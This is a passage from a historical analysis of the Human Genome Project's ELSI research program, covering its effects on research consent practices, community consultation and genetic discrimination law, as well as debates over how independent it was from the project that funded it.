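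The NIH office that interprets the research rules worked with the ELSI program on new guidance. In 1993 the office added a chapter on human genetics to the handbook it sent to institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. Juengst writes that the mere rumor of federal advice led leading institutions, including Johns Hopkins and the University of Utah, to adopt stricter policies. An alliance of about two hundred patients' organizations turned the guidance into a brochure of questions for families to ask researchers. Medical journal editors condemned the common practice of altering family trees before publication to disguise the people in them. They closely followed the arguments of Madison Powers, a philosopher with an ELSI grant who worked on genetic privacy.

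These changes caused little dispute compared with the use of stored tissue. Hospitals and laboratories keep large collections of blood and tissue, often left over from medical care. Researchers had long assumed that they needed no consent to use a sample with no name attached, but ELSI-funded scholars began to question this. CDC scientists had their own reason to worry, because they had been making cell lines for genetic research from identified blood samples collected in a national health survey, without asking the donors about such research.

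The CDC and the ELSI program brought together ELSI researchers, geneticists and pathologists in 1994 for discussions that Boyer and McEwen call "sometimes explosive". Ellen Clayton and her colleagues published the resulting recommendations in JAMA in December 1995. Scientists who wanted to reuse stored samples would have to get new consent from the donors or obtain a formal waiver. Many researchers were furious and said that tracing donors would take time and money, slow research and harm public health. Several professional societies, including those of the pathologists, began writing their own policies.

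According to Boyer and McEwen, scientists eventually adopted the recommendations, which became the basis for much current practice. Their claim holds for the principle that donors should have a say. But researchers now mostly ask for consent to future uses when they first take a sample, which is far cheaper than finding donors years later, the requirement that had caused the revolt. Boyer and McEwen also credit other causes. Combining unnamed DNA with public information made it easy to identify people and their relatives, and police now use ancestry databases to find suspects this way. An ELSI-funded study published in 2010 found that most donors were willing to let researchers reuse their samples but wanted to be asked.

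### The charge of genetic exceptionalism

The scientists who attacked the stored-sample recommendations saw them as an example of genetic exceptionalism, the view that genetic information is so different from other medical information that it needs its own rules. Clinical geneticists made the same complaint about ELSI research on testing. They said that by dwelling on the dangers, ELSI researchers made genetic information seem uniquely frightening, which could itself produce the stigma the researchers were trying to prevent.

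Juengst considers three replies. The first is that the number of new tests makes old problems more urgent, but he concedes that nobody has explained how the problems change as they become more common. The second is that genetics is not special, so all the NIH's institutes should fund research on the social effects of their work, as an Institute of Medicine panel recommended in 1995. The HGP relied mainly on the third, which is historical. People tend to believe that genes define who they are and foretell their future, and governments had forcibly sterilized people because of such beliefs. People are therefore likely to misread a new genetic test, whatever the test itself is like.

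The historical reply is a good reason to study genetics closely, but it doesn't show that genetic information needs separate rules. The ELSI program's own task force on insurance made this point in 1993, arguing that the line between genetic and nongenetic tests was breaking down because most illnesses have both genetic and nongenetic causes and because doctors could use DNA tests to detect infections such as HIV. So ELSI researchers did not uniformly promote exceptionalism. But their funding may have encouraged it, because a scholar who thought the real problem was the privacy of medical records in general still had to present it as a problem of genetics to get this money.

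Boyer and McEwen mention another reply from some ELSI scholars, who argue that enthusiasts did the most to make genes seem exceptional by promoting them as the explanation for nearly all health and disease. This is a fair defense of the scholars, but both groups could have exaggerated how exceptional genes are, for different reasons.

The dispute returned when doctors began to sequence patients' whole genomes. Sequencing someone to explain one illness can also reveal a risk of others. From 2011 NHGRI brought clinicians and ELSI researchers together in a consortium on the use of sequencing in medical care. Some ELSI researchers wanted doctors to limit how many of these unsought findings they passed on. Some clinicians saw this as the old exceptionalism and argued that a doctor might have a duty to pass on anything medically relevant, whether or not the patient wanted to know. The consortium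 reached what Boyer and McEwen call a "truce", and its research led the American College of Medical Genetics to revise its recommendations. Other medical tests raise the same problem, since a scan of an injured back can also reveal a tumor.

### The donors of the reference sequence

HGP scientists had always expected to base the human reference sequence, the standard version of human DNA, on several people. In 1995 it emerged that most of the material they planned to use came from a single "library", a stock of one person's DNA cut into long pieces and copied inside bacteria. The scientists did not think this was serious, because the library was not labeled with the donor's name.

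People in the ELSI community objected to using one person's DNA. If the donor's identity came out, the published sequence might reveal a predisposition to disease and expose the donor and the donor's relatives to discrimination. Relying on a single donor also conflicted with the HGP's public message that the sequence represented all of humanity. The NIH, the DOE and the scientists drew up a procedure for recruiting new donors with proper consent, to make the material more diverse. In 1996 the two agencies issued their first guidance on human subjects in large-scale sequencing. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group reported that other projects in the United States and abroad used the guidance as a model.

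In Boyer and McEwen's account, this was the first time the program's expertise directly affected the daily work of HGP scientists, who had mixed feelings about the possible delay. The caution was later supported when a company announced a genome sequence from a single well-known scientist and drew the kind of criticism the HGP had tried to avoid. Having ELSI staff within the project also helped, since outside critics might not have learned where the HGP's DNA came from until the sequence was published.

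### Consulting communities for the HapMap

After the reference sequence, geneticists wanted to know how people's DNA differs. The International HapMap Project, in preparation by 2001, compared patterns of variation among people of different ancestry. Individual consent could not settle all the ethical questions it raised, because a finding about a few donors could stigmatize everyone who shared their ancestry.

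In the early 1990s, population geneticists proposed a Human Genome Diversity Project to collect DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous peoples. At a workshop in March 1993, William Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant who had studied the genetics of race in prewar blood research, correctly predicted a hostile reaction in the developing world. The project stalled, and the NIH and the DOE declined to back it until its proponents had better relations with the people they wanted to study.

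The ELSI program had also paid Morris Foster to study how two Native American communities decided whether to take part in genetics research, including how much authority each community had over its members. His work supported the idea of consulting a community as well as asking each donor. Around 2000 the program funded another group of researchers on genetic variation, from fields such as anthropology and the history of science. Some of them became formal advisers to the HapMap.

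They advised on which populations to include and how to address local concerns in the study procedures. Their largest contribution, according to Boyer and McEwen, was to insist on consultation with every community that geneticists approached for samples. The communities also had some say in how scientists named the populations their samples represented. The HapMap published guidelines on these names because a careless one can lead people to treat a sample from one place as representative of a whole race.

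The long consultations slowed the project and frustrated some of the geneticists. Boyer and McEwen believe that the consultations protected the HapMap from the accusations of biopiracy, the taking of biological material for others' profit, that had damaged the Diversity Project. The consultations probably helped, but they may not be the only reason, because the Diversity Project had singled out isolated indigenous peoples, who had particular reason to distrust outsiders collecting their blood. The organizers of the 1000 Genomes Project, a larger survey of variation that followed, also consulted communities, but more briefly and in a form adapted to each place.

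### What the portfolio contained and lacked

The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group counted the grants in each area through fiscal 1999. The figures in the table include conferences.

| Area | NIH | DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fair use | 48 | 25 |
| Clinical integration | 75 | a few, jointly with the NIH |
| Ethics of genetics research | 25 | 24 |
| Education and resources | 42 | 46 |
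| Total | over 190 | over 95 |

The grants had produced about 625 items, or about two per project, including journal articles, books, websites, museum exhibits and television series. The group noted, however, that some researchers never reported work they published after their grants ended. ELSI scholars worldwide had produced thousands of books, articles and other materials by 2022, according to Dolan and colleagues, who cite a 2012 paper by Morrissey and Walker on who sets the field's agenda.

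The group's main criticism was that the NIH's grants were too practical, the reverse of the early complaint about speculation. Nearly all the clinical research was applied, mostly on cystic fibrosis and cancer, with few legal, historical or philosophical analyses. Few of the researchers were economists, anthropologists or moral philosophers, and very few project leaders belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. Hardly anyone had studied how commercial interests influenced genomic research and the development of tests. One neglected question, the group said, was whether it was fair to give more protection to people with a genetic predisposition to illness than to people who were likely to fall ill because they were born poor.

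The group thought the program had shifted further toward clinical research in recent years because of the special calls for research on cystic fibrosis and cancer. Clinical research made up about two-fifths of the NIH's ELSI projects in both 1995 and 1999, but its share of the money may well have grown, since clinical studies usually cost more than philosophical work.

The group blamed part of the imbalance on the NIH's standard application, which was long, rigorous and poorly suited to theoretical work. Juengst had joked that NIH scientists found a proposal to write a book as quaint as a graduate student's request to submit a dissertation as an illuminated manuscript. The group recommended simpler grants and a permanent panel of reviewers who knew the applicants' disciplines.

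The lack of good evidence on genetic discrimination was more surprising, since fear of it had helped to create the program. Paul Billings and his colleagues published a study of reported cases in 1992, with DOE funding. It had 138 citations by 2000, but other researchers criticized its methods, and the group suspected that people cited it so often because there was little else to cite. Only a few cases of discrimination had been documented by then, which the group thought might explain the shortage of research, though more work was needed to be sure.

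DOE money paid for a curriculum organization to send teaching materials to more than 30,000 biology teachers, and for another project that trained over 1,200 judges in genetics. None of the education projects the group reviewed had adequately tested whether its audience knew more afterward.

### Centers, training and a shared resource

In 2004 NHGRI began to fund Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research, with help from the DOE and the NIH's child health institute. The centers brought ELSI scholars together with geneticists and clinicians, and were expected to train new researchers and turn findings into policy. Boyer and McEwen report that a prominent HGP scientist had proposed the idea at a 1998 planning meeting, which suggests that some geneticists had come to want this work. Four full centers and three smaller exploratory ones started in 2004, and more than eleven centers had received money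 by 2019. They have studied subjects such as genomic medicine for people with poor access to health care and the use of genetics in psychiatry. A center at Duke University worked on gene patents, which the program had struggled for years to address.

The centers and training grants gave the field a more permanent base than single projects could. In 1996, after NHGRI had shelved a plan to train graduate students as well as people with doctorates, Juengst called for the program to train both. By 2020, training took 18 percent of the ELSI budget, about $4 million, and NHGRI was supporting three university programs that trained them (Dolan and colleagues).

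In 2019 NHGRI also funded the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis, which runs a website where researchers can find and share ELSI work. Dolan and Cho belong to the center, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they suspect that NHGRI still gives low priority to studies with no clinical use. They also suggest that a new review of its grants might find gaps in areas critical of genome science.

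The number of centers has since fallen. In 2020 NHGRI invited only existing centers to apply for renewal, and it continued to fund three. The University of Oklahoma center works with American Indian and Alaska Native communities on genomic research, the Vanderbilt center studies genetic privacy, and the University of Utah center studies the screening of whole populations, including newborns and prospective parents.

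## Influence on law and public policy

Doctors, review boards and scientists could adopt the program's advice themselves. Legislators, regulators and judges, who can change the law, also hear from industries, patients' groups and voters, so the research's effect on their decisions is harder to identify. Dolan and colleagues call ELSI research "an upstream contributor to several important legislative and judicial outcomes", including a 1996 law on health insurance, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and a Supreme Court ruling on gene patents.

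A statement that research influenced a law can contain three separate claims. The first is that lawmakers relied on the research's findings or repeated its arguments, which a letter or a speech can prove. The second is that the research changed something, such as what the law says, when it passed or who supported it. Showing this requires finding a feature of the law that came from the research and not from somewhere else. The third is that the law would not have passed without the research, which depends on a judgment about what everyone else would have done.

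### Health insurance and the Clinton reform

Insurers who sell policies to individuals estimate each applicant's risk of illness and may raise the price or refuse coverage. A genetic test could make a healthy person look like a bad risk. After the Health Insurance Association of America invited the ELSI Working Group to help it develop a policy, the group set up a task force on the problem in January 1991. The task force's members came from insurers, companies' benefit plans, patients' groups and universities, and several had ELSI grants. The NIH program was also paying $518,097 for a study of how a complete genome map would affect insurance.

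The task force concluded that the only secure protection was to end individual underwriting. It recommended that everyone have access to a basic program of health services, at a price that did not depend on past, present or future health, and that the program cover genetic services on the same terms as any others.

Juengst writes that this report went to the White House task force on health care reform in 1992, as do Dolan and colleagues, but Bill Clinton did not take office until January 1993. According to Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, NIH staff circulated a draft in November 1992 and the final report came out in May 1993, so the White House probably saw a draft first. Wexler, the group's chair, briefed Hillary Clinton on it at an awards dinner. According to Juengst, Mrs. Clinton made the argument part of her public case for reform, and the administration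 put the recommendations into its 1993 bill.

There is good evidence that the task force's work was used, but much weaker evidence that it shaped Clinton's health bill, which Congress never passed. Clinton had already campaigned on health coverage for everyone, and a bill that covers everyone regardless of health does what the task force wanted. Genetic testing gave the reformers another example of what was wrong with underwriting. Some genome scientists thought even this was outside the project's purpose, and one said that if the advisers wanted to reform health care, they should "let Hillary pay for it".

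In 1996 Congress passed a narrower law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, mainly to help workers keep their coverage when they changed jobs. Insurers had often refused to pay for conditions that new members already had. The act limited this practice, and it bars group plans from counting a genetic test result as an existing condition if the person has no diagnosis. Dolan and colleagues present this provision as a later result of the task force's work, but it is a separate rule for genetic information, which the task force had argued against.

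A July 1995 workshop on genetic discrimination in health insurance is a likelier source. The Working Group ran it with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a partnership of government and private groups. The workshop plausibly contributed to the act, but most of the evidence for this is its timing. The act would probably have passed without it, since the act's main purpose had nothing to do with genes. The act also did little for people who bought their own policies, the group most exposed to underwriting.

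The insurance industry was working on the same question. Its two main trade associations formed a task force of chief executives, which issued its own report. A committee of the life insurers' association recommended voluntary confidentiality programs and uniform state privacy laws. According to Hanna, the executives urged insurers to act while public opinion was unsettled. She doubted that insurers, employers and unions would accept a small government panel's recommendations when their own organizations had already taken positions.

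### Employers and the disabilities act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids employers to use medical examinations to choose among job applicants, but it does not mention genetic tests. In April 1991 the Working Group assembled experts on law, genetics and the humanities, and then sent a statement to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was writing the regulations. The group asked the commission to treat decisions based on a person's genes as discrimination, even when the employer's concern was that the person might have an affected child. It also asked for limits on the medical examinations employers may require after a job offer, and for protection of employees' genetic privacy.

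The commission adopted none of this in its final regulations. It reasoned that a test for future risk or carrier status does not identify an existing disability, so the ban covered only tests that diagnose a disease a person already has. Hanna thought the refusal reflected the strength of the legislative compromise behind the act, which she expected would be hard to change.

But the commission changed its position. Juengst describes three years of argument behind the scenes among the commission, ELSI grantees, the Senate committee on disability policy and the Justice Department. By April 1995 the commission had agreed that the act covered every kind of genetic testing before employment. Hanna's account, which rests largely on interviews from 1993, stops before the reversal. Dolan and colleagues report that the program has been credited with influencing Congress to extend the act, but the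 commission extended it by reinterpreting the law, which Congress had not amended.

Of all the cases, this one has the best evidence that the program contributed to the outcome. The commission reversed its answer after the program's advisers and grantees pressed it. This account comes from Juengst, who ran the NIH program during the argument, and he says the Senate committee and the Justice Department also played a part. The program may have been necessary to the reversal, because he names nobody else who raised the question with the commission in 1991. The new interpretation was less secure than a statute, because a court could reject it or later commissioners could drop it.

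### A model law on genetic privacy

The DOE used its smaller program more directly. Juengst says that it "more or less" commissioned a group of studies on how organizations collect and store genetic information, partly to produce a model privacy law. According to Dolan and colleagues, reviewers in 2000 singled out a draft "genetic privacy act" by George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, as one of the program's accomplishments. The researchers presented their work in 1994, and a legislator introduced the model law in Maryland in the spring of 1995. The legislature was still discussing the bill when Juengst wrote.

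When a legislature takes up a text that researchers wrote, their work has very clearly been used. But Congress did not enact the model, so this case also shows that use can prove little about influence. Drafting was also the easiest part. Privacy bills had other sponsors and opponents. In the same years, a House committee was trying to create a federal Data Protection Board for personal records of all kinds, but that bill also failed.

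The model law also conflicted with the insurance task force's advice, because it included special protections for genetic information and the task force had rejected a separate category for it. Both positions have reasonable arguments, but a legislator who asked the ELSI programs whether the country needed a separate genetic law would have received two answers, and nobody in either program had the job of choosing between them.

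### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse coverage or set premiums, and employers from using it to hire, fire or promote. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Dolan and colleagues list the act among the ethics program's concrete policy outcomes.

Early research on genetic discrimination showed that some people had been treated badly, but not how often. DeWeese's master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, reviews the main studies. A 1992 study by Paul Billings and his colleagues found 41 reported incidents in 29 cases, 32 involving insurance and seven involving jobs. In 1996, Virginia Lapham and her colleagues surveyed 332 members of genetic support groups. Twenty-five percent believed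 that they or a relative had lost or been denied life insurance because of a genetic disorder, 22 percent health insurance and 13 percent a job. Respondents were reporting their own beliefs about why a company had turned them down, and members of support groups are more likely than others to have had trouble. DeWeese concludes that the early studies did not show widespread discrimination.

The surveys gave better evidence of fear. In Lapham's survey, 9 percent had refused a genetic test because they feared discrimination, and 18 percent had kept genetic information from insurers. Fear also extended well beyond affected families. In a 1998 poll of 1,000 American adults, 85 percent wanted to keep genetic information from employers and 69 percent wanted to keep it from health insurers. A legislator could reasonably support a law because of this fear, since people who avoid tests may miss treatment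 and people who avoid studies slow down research. The genome institute had its own interest in keeping people willing to join studies.

The program influenced the bills most clearly through two workshops, the one on insurance in July 1995 and another on the workplace in October 1996, which both produced recommendations for state and federal lawmakers. DeWeese compared these recommendations with the bills introduced in Congress in 1999 and 2000. She also asked people involved in the program, its evaluation and the legislation whether the bills had incorporated the recommendations wholly or in part. She concluded that the program "made a substantial impact on forming this legislation".

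DeWeese's comparison supports the view that the recommendations were used, and makes it likely that they contributed to the content of the bills. It cannot rule out a common source, because anyone who wanted to stop insurers and employers from using genetic information would have proposed similar prohibitions. The survey has the same difficulty, since many of the people best placed to know where the ideas came from had worked on the recommendations themselves. DeWeese also wrote before there was a law, so her evidence is about the bills.

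The case that ELSI research was necessary for the federal law on genetic discrimination is weak. Some state legislatures had taken up the issue by the early 1990s, when ELSI researchers began surveying their bills. Patients' groups and breast cancer organizations wanted a federal law for their own reasons. The research also appears to have had limited influence on what the law covered. Life insurance was the most common complaint in Lapham's survey, but the final act excluded it, following the political bargain more closely than the survey evidence.

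Some of the influence may have come from the genome institute itself rather than the ethics research it funded. Its director, Francis Collins, testified for a law against genetic discrimination in 2000. He was a famous scientist with access to members of both parties, and he could cite the workshops' recommendations. But the director of a genome institute with no ethics program might also have favored the law, because patients who fear discrimination are less likely to volunteer for genetic studies.

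### Gene patents

The program largely neglected patents in its first years. Although the 1990 call for applications included commercialization, Cook-Deegan told Hanna that the Working Group had assumed other staff at the genome center were handling commercial questions. Hanna found no sign that the group had examined the project's effect on science, and only one directly related grant, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of the links between universities and industry in genetics. Yet in 1992 a dispute over patenting gene fragments set Watson against Bernadine Healy, the NIH's director, and contributed to his resignation. Congress assigned the question to its Office of Technology Assessment, and the White House to an interagency science committee.

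The later case concerned Myriad Genetics, a Utah company with patents on two genes whose mutations cause inherited breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad used the patents to stop other laboratories from testing for the mutations. Medical societies, researchers and patients sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating naturally occurring DNA does not make it patentable, though some DNA made in the laboratory can be patented.

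Dolan and colleagues say that ELSI findings informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics, which became part of the evidence in the case. Much of this research probably came from the Duke University center. This gives some support to the claim that the research was used, but it is doubtful that it contributed to the ruling. The Court was deciding whether an isolated gene is a product of nature, and that does not depend on whether patents make tests expensive or hard to get, the subject on which ELSI researchers had most to say. The plaintiffs would have had their main legal argument without the research, and the Justice Department, which had more weight with the Court than any grantee, had also argued against patents on isolated natural DNA.

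### The time from grant to law

The NIH made its first ELSI grants in fiscal 1990, and President George W. Bush signed the nondiscrimination act 18 years later, in May 2008. The table gives the corresponding interval for the other cases and a judgment on each of the three claims.

| Outcome | Years after the first grants | Use | Contribution | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton health bill, 1993 (failed) | 3 | Yes | An added argument | No law |
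| Employment commission's position, 1995 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Maryland genetic privacy bill, 1995 | 5 | Yes | Supplied the text | No law by early 1996 |
| Genetic provision in the 1996 insurance act | 6 | Likely | Plausible | Unproven |
| Nondiscrimination act, 2008 | 18 | Yes | Probably, to its content | Unlikely |
| Myriad ruling, 2013 | 23 | Yes | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

Research took about five of the 18 years, from the program's first grants to the 1995 recommendations on insurance, and the law took another 13. The Senate passed an earlier version 95 to 0 in October 2003, according to Schoonmaker and Williams's briefing for Congress (*Genetic Testing*, 2004). By July 2004, 237 of the 435 House members had co-sponsored the House version, but three committees still held it. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, and the House did not pass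 it until after Democrats took control in 2007. Better or earlier research on discrimination would probably not have moved those committees.

Genetic tests came into use while the bills were before Congress. During that time, DeWeese counted tests for about 700 genes. People who took them before 2008 had to rely for protection on the employment commission's interpretation, the genetic provision of the 1996 act and whatever laws their state had passed. The program had started early to get ahead of the science, as Watson intended, but this did not lead Congress to pass a law before the tests were in use.

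### The complaint that the program had no route into policy

Critics began saying in the early 1990s that the program could not turn research into policy. The House Committee on Government Operations, which had followed medical privacy for a decade, held a hearing on genetic information on October 17, 1991. According to Human Genome News' *Congress Hears Testimony on ELSI Issues* (1991), members raised insurance, police use of genetic data and the danger of a genetic underclass. Representative Bob Wise asked Healy how a useful legislative recommendation in an ELSI paper would reach Congress. Healy said the papers were independent and open to everyone, and that health officials would review any recommendation that needed legislation and could send it to the White House. As far as she knew, the administration had not yet endorsed one.

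The committee's April 1992 report found that the programs were well designed for research and education but "had no process" for presenting timely and authoritative recommendations to Congress. It also criticized both agencies for lacking a clear timetable or set of priorities. It recommended a federally chartered advisory commission to make policy for the project, as Human Genome News' *House Report Recommends Policy Commission for U.S. Human Genome Project* (1992) announced. Some of the commission's money would have come from the ELSI grants. The committee did not think the Working Group could do the job, because its membership was too narrow to produce proposals with enough political support.

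The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) stated that the Working Group "is not a policy body". In a passage that Juengst quotes, the office added that no formal mechanism brought funded researchers' findings back into the policy process.

Kathi Hanna, a health policy consultant, made the argument most fully. She said that expert reviewers could identify a sound proposal but didn't ensure that anyone studied the most urgent policy question, and that only people trained to write grant applications could propose research. Researchers then published in academic journals and books that few legislators read, and nobody combined the findings into advice. The Working Group had seven members, a temporary legal status and no research staff of its own. It consulted insurers and disability groups when it took up insurance and disability, but had none among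 its members. The process was also slow, and she thought the cystic fibrosis studies, for example, would arrive after much of the policy debate had subsided.

Hanna's model of a better arrangement was the President's Commission on medical ethics, which worked from 1978 to 1983. Its report on gene therapy distinguished treating a patient's own body cells from changing the cells that pass genes to children. Legislators who had been considering restrictions could see that some gene therapy was morally no different from other treatment. The commission also gave the NIH a definite task, reviewing such experiments through an existing committee, which the agency accepted in April 1983. Hanna thought the commission succeeded partly because it held open hearings and published readable reports.

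The three criticisms are weaker together than they seem because they are not independent. Hanna worked as a contractor on the Office of Technology Assessment's paper, and her chapter also draws on the House report. Juengst points out that almost all the critics were arguing for a new national bioethics body, so they had to show that no existing program could do the work. He calls their attacks "friendly fire" because genome officials also wanted a national body. The timing was also unlucky for the program, since the House committee reported before the insurance task force had finished and while the employment commission was still refusing to change its position.

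The program did have routes into policy, despite the complaint that it had none. The insurance report reached the White House, and a model law reached a state legislature. Congress could also ask for advice, as House appropriators did when they requested the National Center for Human Genome Research's *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Human Genome Research* (1991), which set out policy options on the fair use of genetic information. The complaint is still partly justified, because these routes depended on a request from Congress, a sympathetic official or an informal contact, and the program had no regular way of deciding which findings were ready for legislators.

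People who knew the program well shared some of these doubts. Thomas Murray, a member of the Working Group, wrote that experts "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done." According to Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Billings thought the program had failed to create a "regulatory arena" for genetics. The Scientist's *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* reported that other critics, including some scientists and members of Congress, wanted "more solid returns" on about $20 million of spending. In December 1996, the agencies' own evaluators came to a similar view, writing in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* that centers responsible for mapping and sequencing DNA should pay for ELSI research but were not necessarily the best place to make health policy.

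### The "un-commission"

Juengst replied that the critics were looking for the wrong kind of body. He argued that genetic issues fall to hospitals, professional societies, journals, agencies and legislatures, each of which listens to different people, so the program should pay for knowledge and for a community of experts who could take it wherever an issue came up. He called this an "un-commission", with no fixed membership or official conclusions, that would keep supporting people who tried to change policy themselves. He compared the task to a civil rights campaign, in which committed and well-informed groups have to grow before major legal changes become possible.

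He also doubted that ordinary commissions did better. They are temporary, and politicians can control or abandon them. Congress had created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985, but the members of Congress who oversaw it disagreed over abortion, and it closed without issuing a report. Grantees could stay with an issue for years, and the First Amendment gave them more protection from political pressure than commissioners had. They could also notice problems that were on nobody's agenda. His main example was the guidance on family studies in genetics, which grew out of unplanned contributions by scientists, patients' groups and a philosopher.

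The people who acted on that guidance were mostly researchers, review boards and journal editors, many of them already close to the NIH, who could change their practice without a vote. In the legislative and regulatory cases, by contrast, the insurance recommendations came from a task force that was in effect a small commission, though Juengst says its members relied heavily on the grantees' work. The Working Group put the question to the employment commission, and grantees then helped argue the point for three years. The program influenced government most when scholars who knew the subject worked with a body that could address an official on their behalf.

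Collins moved toward the critics' position after he took over. In 1993 he argued that the Working Group should become a more deliberative, policymaking body. He gave it two professional staff members, paid from the budget for his own new laboratories, and adopted task forces as its standard way of making recommendations. Juengst thought this was a mistake because it raised expectations the group could not meet and drew staff away from the grantees. He suggested spending $100,000 a year on ten commissioned papers as a cheaper way to respond quickly to new issues. The new approach did produce one quicker result. According to BioCentury's *Genetic Testing* (1997), a task force on genetic testing asked the health secretary in October 1997 to create an advisory committee to identify tests needing "stringent scrutiny". The secretary chartered a committee the following June.

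Burke and colleagues took the argument further in 2015, drawing on the program's Centers of Excellence, which NHGRI had expected to turn their findings into policy. According to Dolan and colleagues, Burke's group concluded that it would be a mistake to require ELSI programs to show a direct effect on policy. The history of the nondiscrimination act supports this conclusion. Judged by laws passed, the research on discrimination would have looked like a failure in 2007 and a success in 2008, although the research had not changed. Such a test would also reward scholars for choosing subjects on which a bill was already moving and penalize work like the early studies of gene editing, which had no bill to influence.

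The program had promised policy options as well as scholarship. Its first five-year plan included developing them, and Representative Obey had insisted on them in 1990. The program had no control over what Congress did with its options, but it can fairly be judged on whether it produced usable ones. It produced them for insurance and employment within a few years. Its early record on patents was poor, and it produced a complete draft privacy law that conflicted with its other advice.

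In a 2003 white paper, advisers to NHGRI wrote that the institute had no mandate to oversee policy development. They proposed that ELSI researchers produce the knowledge and that the institute's policy office choose which findings to bring to policymakers. That office would have reported to the institute's director. Two years later, the same advisers still listed translating findings into policy as a persistent challenge. Dolan and colleagues think NHGRI should either stop requiring policy products from academics or train and pay some of them to do the job properly, and that agencies outside the NIH should make the policy itself.

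## Independence from the project that paid

The NIH's genome center paid the ELSI program's grantees, employed its staff and could dismiss most of its advisers. Scholars argued from the start about whether anyone could examine the HGP critically on those terms. The answer depends on the kind of freedom, since a researcher who can publish any conclusion may still find no funding for certain questions, and an adviser who can raise any question may still need permission to issue a statement. In practice the program's researchers had much more freedom than its advisers.

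### The question no grant could ask

In January 1991 the NIH paid for a workshop to rank the social policy questions that most needed research. Dolan and colleagues list the four questions the workshop produced, all of which concerned the effects of genetic knowledge and repeated topics already in the program's 1990 call for applications.

George Annas, the law professor who later drafted the genetic privacy act, published the priorities with Sherman Elias, a physician. Both were early grantees. They remarked that "perhaps the most important social policy issue of all", whether the HGP should go ahead at that time, had received no rating. This did not surprise them. Juengst quotes them as saying that the project was "not the appropriate funder" for an independent assessment of its own priority.

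The biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writer Elijah Wald saw the same omission as a reason to distrust the program. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* cites their 1993 book, *Exploding the Gene Myth*, for the complaints that a fox was guarding the chicken coop and that the program's first list of issues left out whether the HGP deserved so much money when other needs were competing for it.

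Juengst sided with Annas and Elias because the program started from the assumption that genome research was worth doing. On that view, the exclusion followed from the program's purpose and needed no written rule.

The exclusion probably did little harm to the decision about the HGP itself. A favorable assessment paid for with genome money would have had little credibility, and other bodies could evaluate the project. The National Research Council and the Office of Technology Assessment had both examined the case for it in 1988, and Congress could reconsider it in every annual budget. The effect on scholarship was more serious. The program was the largest single source of money for bioethics research, so it could draw scholars away from questions about the project itself and toward what Juengst called its "downstream" applications. He noted that all four areas the ELSI Working Group chose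 for policy work in 1990 were downstream.

The institute's interests could also affect less fundamental questions. Dolan and colleagues point out that NHGRI wants genome research to lead to medical use, which requires thousands of people to join studies, doctors to adopt the new tools and patients to accept them. This gives the institute a reason to prefer research that removes obstacles. Dolan and colleagues suspect, without having reviewed the grants, that many of the projects were designed to recruit the public.

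NHGRI has only partly controlled which questions get studied, because most of the money (68 percent in 2020) goes to researchers' own proposals, though the program limits what it will consider.

### Scholars who stayed out

Critics who thought the money would compromise them could choose not to apply. The Council for Responsible Genetics did so, as the first section described. Juengst heard about the decision in February 1990 from Jonathan Beckwith, who later joined the Working Group. Beckwith was himself skeptical of the HGP, and according to Hanna's chapter in *Society's Choices* (1995), Watson felt strongly that Beckwith should be in the group. So the project sought out at least one critic as an adviser.

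Juengst thought that money could affect scholars' conclusions "at a subliminal level", through gratitude, intimidation or worry about the next grant. But he added that people without grants faced other pressures. Those whose applications failed might be disappointed, and those who refused on principle might be suspicious or proud. He concluded that these influences were too subtle to do much about.

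A grantee who hopes for a renewal has to consider how the funder will see her work, and the funder benefits if she is cautious. A disappointed applicant is in a different situation, because she may be biased but no one gains by keeping her that way. Outside reviewers, most of them academics, judge the renewal, which considerably weakens the pressure on the grantee.

If the strongest opponents refuse the money, the funded research will be less critical on average than opinion in the field, even if no funded scholar tones down their work.

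Juengst suggested watching for systematic differences of opinion between funded and unfunded scholars. He did not make the comparison himself, and Dolan and colleagues do not report one in their history of the program's three decades. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because a difference could mean that grants had changed people's views or that people with certain views had applied. A better test would compare applicants whose proposals scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it, since the two groups would probably have started with similar opinions. The program received only about 75 applications a year in the early 1990s, so finding enough of these applicants would take many years of records.

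### Peer review and the conference on crime

Juengst defended the program mainly by pointing to its use of ordinary peer-reviewed grants. Under federal rules, these grants left researchers unusually free to decide how to proceed. American scientists had devised the system to protect their freedom while using public money, and it protected ELSI grantees too. Juengst observed that this latitude constantly caused tension in the rest of the HGP, because it let scientists stray from the project's goals.

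The NIH once canceled a grant that reviewers had approved for a conference on genetics and crime, then reinstated it after a national controversy. Juengst called this the program's "one embarrassing political infringement" on peer review, and argued that the size of the controversy showed how reliable the protection of peer review usually was.

The episode supports him up to a point, since officials did restore the grant. But it also shows that they could overrule reviewers, and that they reversed themselves at least partly out of embarrassment. A conference on crime attracts reporters, but a historian whose proposal on an obscure subject is delayed or turned down has no such help. The extra scrutiny of historical and philosophical projects under Collins, which Juengst complained about, was milder interference than cancellation but much harder to detect.

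Juengst's word "political" also suggests that the pressure did not come from genome scientists protecting their project. The NIH answers to Congress and the White House, and the subject of genes and crime is likely to offend many people who have no opinion about the HGP. Any NIH program that took up the subject would have risked the same pressure, whichever institute paid for it.

### Grantees who criticized the project

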